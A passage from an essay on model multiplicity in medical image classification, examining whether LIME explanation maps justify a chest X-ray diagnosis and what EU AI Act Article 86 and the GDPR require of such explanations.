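1. Equally accurate models exist for the task.
2. They have different grounds for the same decision.
3. Nothing in the data favours one of them.
4. Therefore, the ground that the hospital offers depends partly on a developer's choice, and not only on the patient.

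**Equally accurate models.** In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiment, with 1,000 networks, all but two copies had confidence intervals for accuracy that overlapped with that of the best copy in their group.

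This test is lenient. For breast ultrasound, with only 156 test images, the ResNet50 copies counted as indistinguishable even though their accuracy varied by up to 16%. McNemar's test compares two networks on the same images and is better at detecting differences. With this test, only 12% of the ConvNeXt copies for abdominal CT scans were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. Every combination still had some indistinguishable copies, so the premise holds, but models often count as "equally accurate" only because the test set is too small to separate them.

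Two classifiers can have different LIME maps and still base their decisions on the same signs. Retrained copies of a network often have clearly different maps, even when their outputs are nearly the same. An enlarged heart often accompanies oedema, and the first classifier might also output "oedema" if it were given only the heart. Both classifiers could then use both signs, and their maps would differ only in which sign ranks first. In the cross-tests by Jiang and colleagues, most networks stayed fairly confident when given the pixels that mattered most to another network. The premise that the two classifiers have different grounds is therefore weaker than a comparison of maps suggests. To establish it, the hospital would have to test each classifier on the region highlighted in the other's map.

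Freiesleben and colleagues defend a strong form of the premise that nothing favours one model over another. They consider models produced by the same selection process, with the same data and required performance, but with different choices along the way. Some of these choices are informed, such as the type of model, some are conventional, such as the learning rate, and some are arbitrary, such as the random seed. They argue that all the resulting models have equal epistemic standing, meaning that each has an equal claim to represent the true relationship. They group models by selection process rather than by accuracy alone because this also ensures that the models fit the developers' background knowledge equally well.

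On the usual evidence, the results for medical images support Freiesleben and colleagues. Lockfisch and colleagues found that accuracy on validation images poorly predicted accuracy on test images, and that the copy for which they had tuned the learning rate was no better than the others. But a developer can run more tests. Testing the models on X-rays from another hospital, or on X-rays with the bed label edited out, might show that one model relies on the label and another doesn't. Models can therefore be called equally good only relative to the tests done so far. Freiesleben and colleagues allow for this, since their argument applies only if the decision maker has no good reason to consider the chosen model better.

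With these qualifications, the argument shows that the reason given for the classifier's decision depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with the patient. That reason may still justify the decision, even if equally good models rely on different ones. Two radiologists can diagnose oedema from different signs, and both can be justified. But the argument does rule out presenting the map as the only reason the evidence supports.

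### When the models disagree about the patient

Multiplicity is more serious when equally good models give different answers. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a simple bound. Let q be the probability that a model drawn at random from the equally good ones answers "oedema". If "oedema" is the epistemically correct answer, a random model is wrong with probability 1 − q, and if it isn't, with probability q. Either way,

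P(wrong) ≥ min(q, 1 − q)

If 35 of 50 models predict oedema and 15 don't, the estimated probability that a randomly chosen model is wrong about this patient is at least 30%. If all 50 predict oedema but have 50 different maps, the lower bound is zero. A bound of zero doesn't show that the prediction is right, but the patient can't use this argument to overturn a decision merely because the models' grounds for it differ.

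Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, argue that looking only at predictions underestimates the harm. By their definition, two models h₁ and h₂ exhibit multiplicity if

δᵢ(h₁, h₂) ≤ εᵢ for every performance measure i, and δ_M(h₁, h₂) > ε_M

where each δ is the difference between the models on some measure and each ε is a tolerance. The measure M can be anything that matters to the person affected, including the explanation. Their main example is hiring. A rejected applicant may follow the advice that an explanation implies, only to find that an updated model, no more accurate than the old one, works differently. They also argue that if members of a protected group face more arbitrariness than others, this can count as discrimination under Canadian law, but that legal arguments against arbitrariness as such are lacking.

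X-ray patients do not usually act on the explanation map, so a change in the map harms them less than it would harm a job applicant, but a change in diagnosis may do far more harm. Lockfisch and colleagues cite the philosophers Creel and Hellman, who hold that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself unless some other right requires decisions to be non-arbitrary. Lockfisch and colleagues argue that patients have such rights to informed consent and to consistent, evidence-based treatment.

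### What would overturn the diagnosis?

The patient might hope to use the LIME map to challenge the decision. Suppose the map gave the hazy area a negative weight for "oedema", although haze there makes oedema more likely. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if such a rule of thumb is correct and LIME's formula fits closely enough, the model's probability must be wrong for some input near the case, though not necessarily for the case itself. Nearly every model makes errors somewhere nearby, so this is a weak reason to reverse a decision. It is weaker still for images, because the nearby inputs include X-rays with large parts greyed out, which are unlike any real patient's X-ray.

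They identify three kinds of evidence that can be enough to reverse a decision. Applied to the X-ray, these are:

- **Conflicting predictions.** Many equally good models do not find oedema in this X-ray.
- **Incorrect input.** The X-ray belongs to another patient, or a technician mirrored it, and the classifier gives a different answer for the right one.
- **Overruling evidence.** A fever and a blood test point to pneumonia. The classifier never received this information, so its answer may have been the best one for the X-ray alone.

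The patient needs access to the input, a way to submit corrected or additional information, and a report of how much comparable models agree, none of which requires an attribution map.

### A true account of the model that decided

One reply to the argument from multiplicity is that an explanation concerns only the model that made the decision. If the triage system used the first classifier, and hiding or editing the lower right lung lowers its score, then the map is true regardless of what a second classifier would have done. Similarly, a doctor's account of a diagnosis doesn't become false because a colleague would have cited another sign.

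This argument is right about explanation, but it doesn't establish justification. The hospital can truthfully say what moved the score without showing that this should have affected it. The argument also assumes that the map is faithful, which often depends on the mask and the settings.

### Reliability without an explanation

Another reply is that the hospital doesn't need to know what the classifier bases its decisions on if the classifier is reliable enough. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it works, because experience and trials showed that it worked. London argued that careful testing of accuracy can justify the use of an opaque system in the same way, and that demanding an explanation may lead a hospital to choose a less accurate system.

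This is the best of the replies about whether using the classifier is justified. It also greatly weakens the argument from multiplicity, because if fifty models are equally reliable, the hospital has good reason to use any of them and doesn't have to show that its choice was the only reasonable one.

Justifying a decision by the classifier's reliability has two limits. First, the classifier must be reliable for the patients on whom the hospital uses it. The DenseNet that missed nearly all oedema cases at Stanford had detected far more at its training hospital. Second, reliability is an average, so it supports a decision about an individual patient only if there is no sign that the patient is an exception. Such signs include disagreement among equally reliable models and an explanation map that highlights a bed label. An explanation can therefore undermine a justification based on reliability,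 although it cannot provide one.

### Agreement among models as evidence

Developers can also use multiplicity by training several models and treating their agreement as evidence. Lockfisch and colleagues combined two, five or ten copies into an ensemble that answers only if all its members agree, and otherwise abstains and leaves the case to a doctor. For ResNet50, the table shows how often a second network gave the same answer as the first, and how often a second ensemble of ten gave the same answer as the first ensemble on images the first ensemble had answered.

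| Images | Single networks | Ensembles of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Abdominal CT | 95.9% | 97.5% |
| Retinal scans | 94.6% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Breast ultrasound | 90.0% | 87.9% |

The ensembles' figures are conservative because cases in which the second ensemble abstained do not count in their favour. This probably explains the fall for breast ultrasound, where the copies disagreed most. When the ensembles did give an answer, they were correct more often than single networks, but they left more patients without one.

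Unanimity is weaker evidence for chest X-rays than the table suggests. Even the most accurate ResNet50 copy was wrong on 16.8% of the test findings, yet two copies disagreed on only about 3.3%. Each finding is a yes-or-no label, so when two copies disagree, exactly one is wrong. Both copies must have been wrong on at least 15% of the findings, about nine tenths of their errors, so abstaining when they disagree would barely lower the error rate. Lockfisch and colleagues also report that many X-ray errors remain in the ensembles, and attribute them to systematic biases shared by the members.

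The copies had the same pretrained network and training data, so their decisions are not independent. If the training data associate a bed label with oedema, all ten copies may learn to use it. Networks with different designs and pretraining would provide a better check, and differences between their maps can help the hospital. If one network relies on the lung and another on the heart, and each region contains a real sign of oedema, their agreement on a diagnosis is stronger evidence than that of two networks with the same map.

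A more accurate network can also reduce the disagreement. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a small EfficientNet with a larger one, accuracy on retinal scans rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of scans on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On chest X-rays, neither figure changed much, but 5% of cases went from full agreement to disagreement or the reverse, so changing the model can still alter which patients receive an arbitrary answer.

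Lay people also prefer to leave disputed cases to a doctor. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) presented people with eight tasks with different stakes and asked how to decide when two equally good models disagree. The options included using the original model anyway, training a more complex model, choosing at random and asking a human expert. Participants clearly preferred the expert, and strongly opposed choosing at random or ignoring the disagreement. Learning about multiplicity, the existence of equally good models that disagree, made them more likely to doubt the fairness of a model's outcomes, but did not make them think that using the model was inappropriate.

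Training several models isn't always practical. Ganesh and colleagues think the models that the recruitment company HireVue uses to assess video interviews are too complex to train often enough. But Lockfisch and colleagues found that as few as five copies helped considerably, which is feasible for an X-ray classifier.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop explaining black boxes and build models that people can understand directly. An explanation by a separate, simpler model cannot be entirely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the original. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases, users cannot know whether theirs is one of them. Rudin added that attribution maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's examples, a network's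 maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on an image of a husky.

Rudin also questioned the assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate, partly because of multiplicity. If very many models are about equally accurate, some are probably simple enough to understand. Rudin found this argument most convincing for data with meaningful variables, such as age or the number of previous offences.

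Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and the useful features have to be learned. To address this, Rudin, Chen, Li and others developed a network that compares parts of an image with prototypes, which are small pieces of training images. For the X-ray, it might show that one patch resembles a patch from an earlier patient with oedema, and how many points this adds to the score. On photographs of birds, the accuracy of such networks came within a few percentage points of that of ordinary ones.

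The explanations from such a network are actual steps in its calculation, which LIME can't guarantee. But the network measures similarity with learned features that remain opaque. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that slight noise or image compression, hardly visible to a person, could change which patches the network rated as similar. A doctor who reads "this looks like that" may still not know in what respect the two are alike.

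Multiplicity also affects interpretable models. The concept bottleneck models of Feng and colleagues were equally accurate but relied on very different concepts. When a model is interpretable, the stated ground for a decision can be the true one, but that doesn't make it the only reasonable one. Interpretability does make the ground easier to criticise, so a hospital has good reason to prefer an interpretable model that performs as well as a black box.

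### When the explainer has something to lose

Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that explanations added after the fact fail when the explainer and the person affected have opposed interests. A hospital that faces a complaint has a reason to choose a misleading map, whereas a developer who explains a classifier to improve it does not. The hospital also controls the model, the explanation method and the settings, while the patient usually has access to none of them.

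Without lying, the hospital could vary the superpixels, the mask colour, the kernel width and the number of regions shown, then hand over the map that looks most sensible. Suppose each combination of settings independently has a 30% chance of producing a map that looks medically plausible. Ten combinations would then have a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of producing at least one such map. Multiplicity also lets a developer choose, among equally accurate models, the one with the most presentable maps.

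Bordt and colleagues hold that better methods will not remove the conflict, because a complex model has no agreed correct explanation against which to check the one provided. Fixing the method and settings before any complaint arises, or having an independent body make the map, would prevent the hospital from selecting a convenient map but would not show that the prescribed settings are the right ones. An independent body with access to the classifier could get better evidence than a map by testing the classifier directly, for example by editing the bed label out of X-rays. Bordt and colleagues likewise conclude that other mechanisms often serve the purposes of transparency laws better.

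How far the objection applies depends on timing. Both sides want the right diagnosis while the patient is waiting for treatment, but their interests diverge after a harmful mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the decision maker wants to correct errors, and leave open who should provide and assess the evidence when the decision maker does not.

### What EU law requires

Two European laws give people a right to an explanation. One is Article 86 of the AI Act. According to the text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, which the European Commission runs, the right arises when

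- a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, takes a decision on the basis of the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one for critical infrastructure; and
- the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

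Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed other rules for high-risk systems but not this one. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the consolidated Act's exceptions, and Article 86 is not among them. Its practical effect is less certain for now, because the rules that determine which Annex III systems count as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, the date that European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) also gives for Annex III systems. Systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

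Many medical classifiers fall outside Article 86, which covers only systems listed in Annex III. The Act regulates AI in medical devices mainly through Annex I, for which the law firm Reed Smith gives a compliance date of 2 August 2028. But Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so the patient in the example could have a right to an explanation that a patient with the same X-ray in an ordinary clinic would not have.

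The other law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU Court of Justice interpreted on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A woman had been unable to get a mobile phone contract because an automated check rated her as a poor credit risk. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result. A company that invokes trade secrets must submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

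This right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about credit scores, the Court interpreted "decision" broadly, so a score can itself be a decision if others rely on it heavily. The right would probably not apply if a doctor examined the X-ray independently, but it might still apply if the doctor merely confirmed the classifier's answer.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the Court's standard should also govern Article 86, because both concern meaningful explanations and are meant to make other rights effective. This is plausible, but it is an advocacy group's view, not a ruling. Freiesleben and colleagues go further, suggesting that the GDPR arguably entitles people to learn how much equally good models disagree about them, and to try the model with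 other inputs.

### Would a LIME map be enough?

Neither Article 86 nor the judgment requires a particular technique, so a hospital could include a LIME map in its explanation, but the map alone would probably not satisfy either of them.

Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A patient cannot learn from a highlighted lung whether a doctor reviewed the X-ray, what the cut-off was, or whether the triage system also considered age and symptoms. The map shows an area but not the finding, and most patients could not tell what the colours imply about their illness.

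The Court's standard is also hard to meet with LIME, because it concerns the principles *actually* applied and LIME's weights describe the surrogate model, which may fit the classifier poorly. The Court's suggestion about different data is closer to what perturbation methods do. An explanation of this kind would be "If this area had looked normal, the probability of oedema would have been 0.35, below our cut-off." But LIME's weights are averages over many maskings, so they don't establish this. The hospital would have to replace the area with normal-looking lung and run the classifier again.

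A better answer would tell the patient in plain words that a classifier found signs of oedema, that its probability of 0.82 was above the 0.5 cut-off, and what part a doctor played. It would also give the classifier's result on the edited X-ray, how often the classifier is wrong on the hospital's own patients, and how to submit further evidence, such as the blood test. The map could illustrate this account, with its method and settings stated so that an expert acting for the patient could reproduce it.
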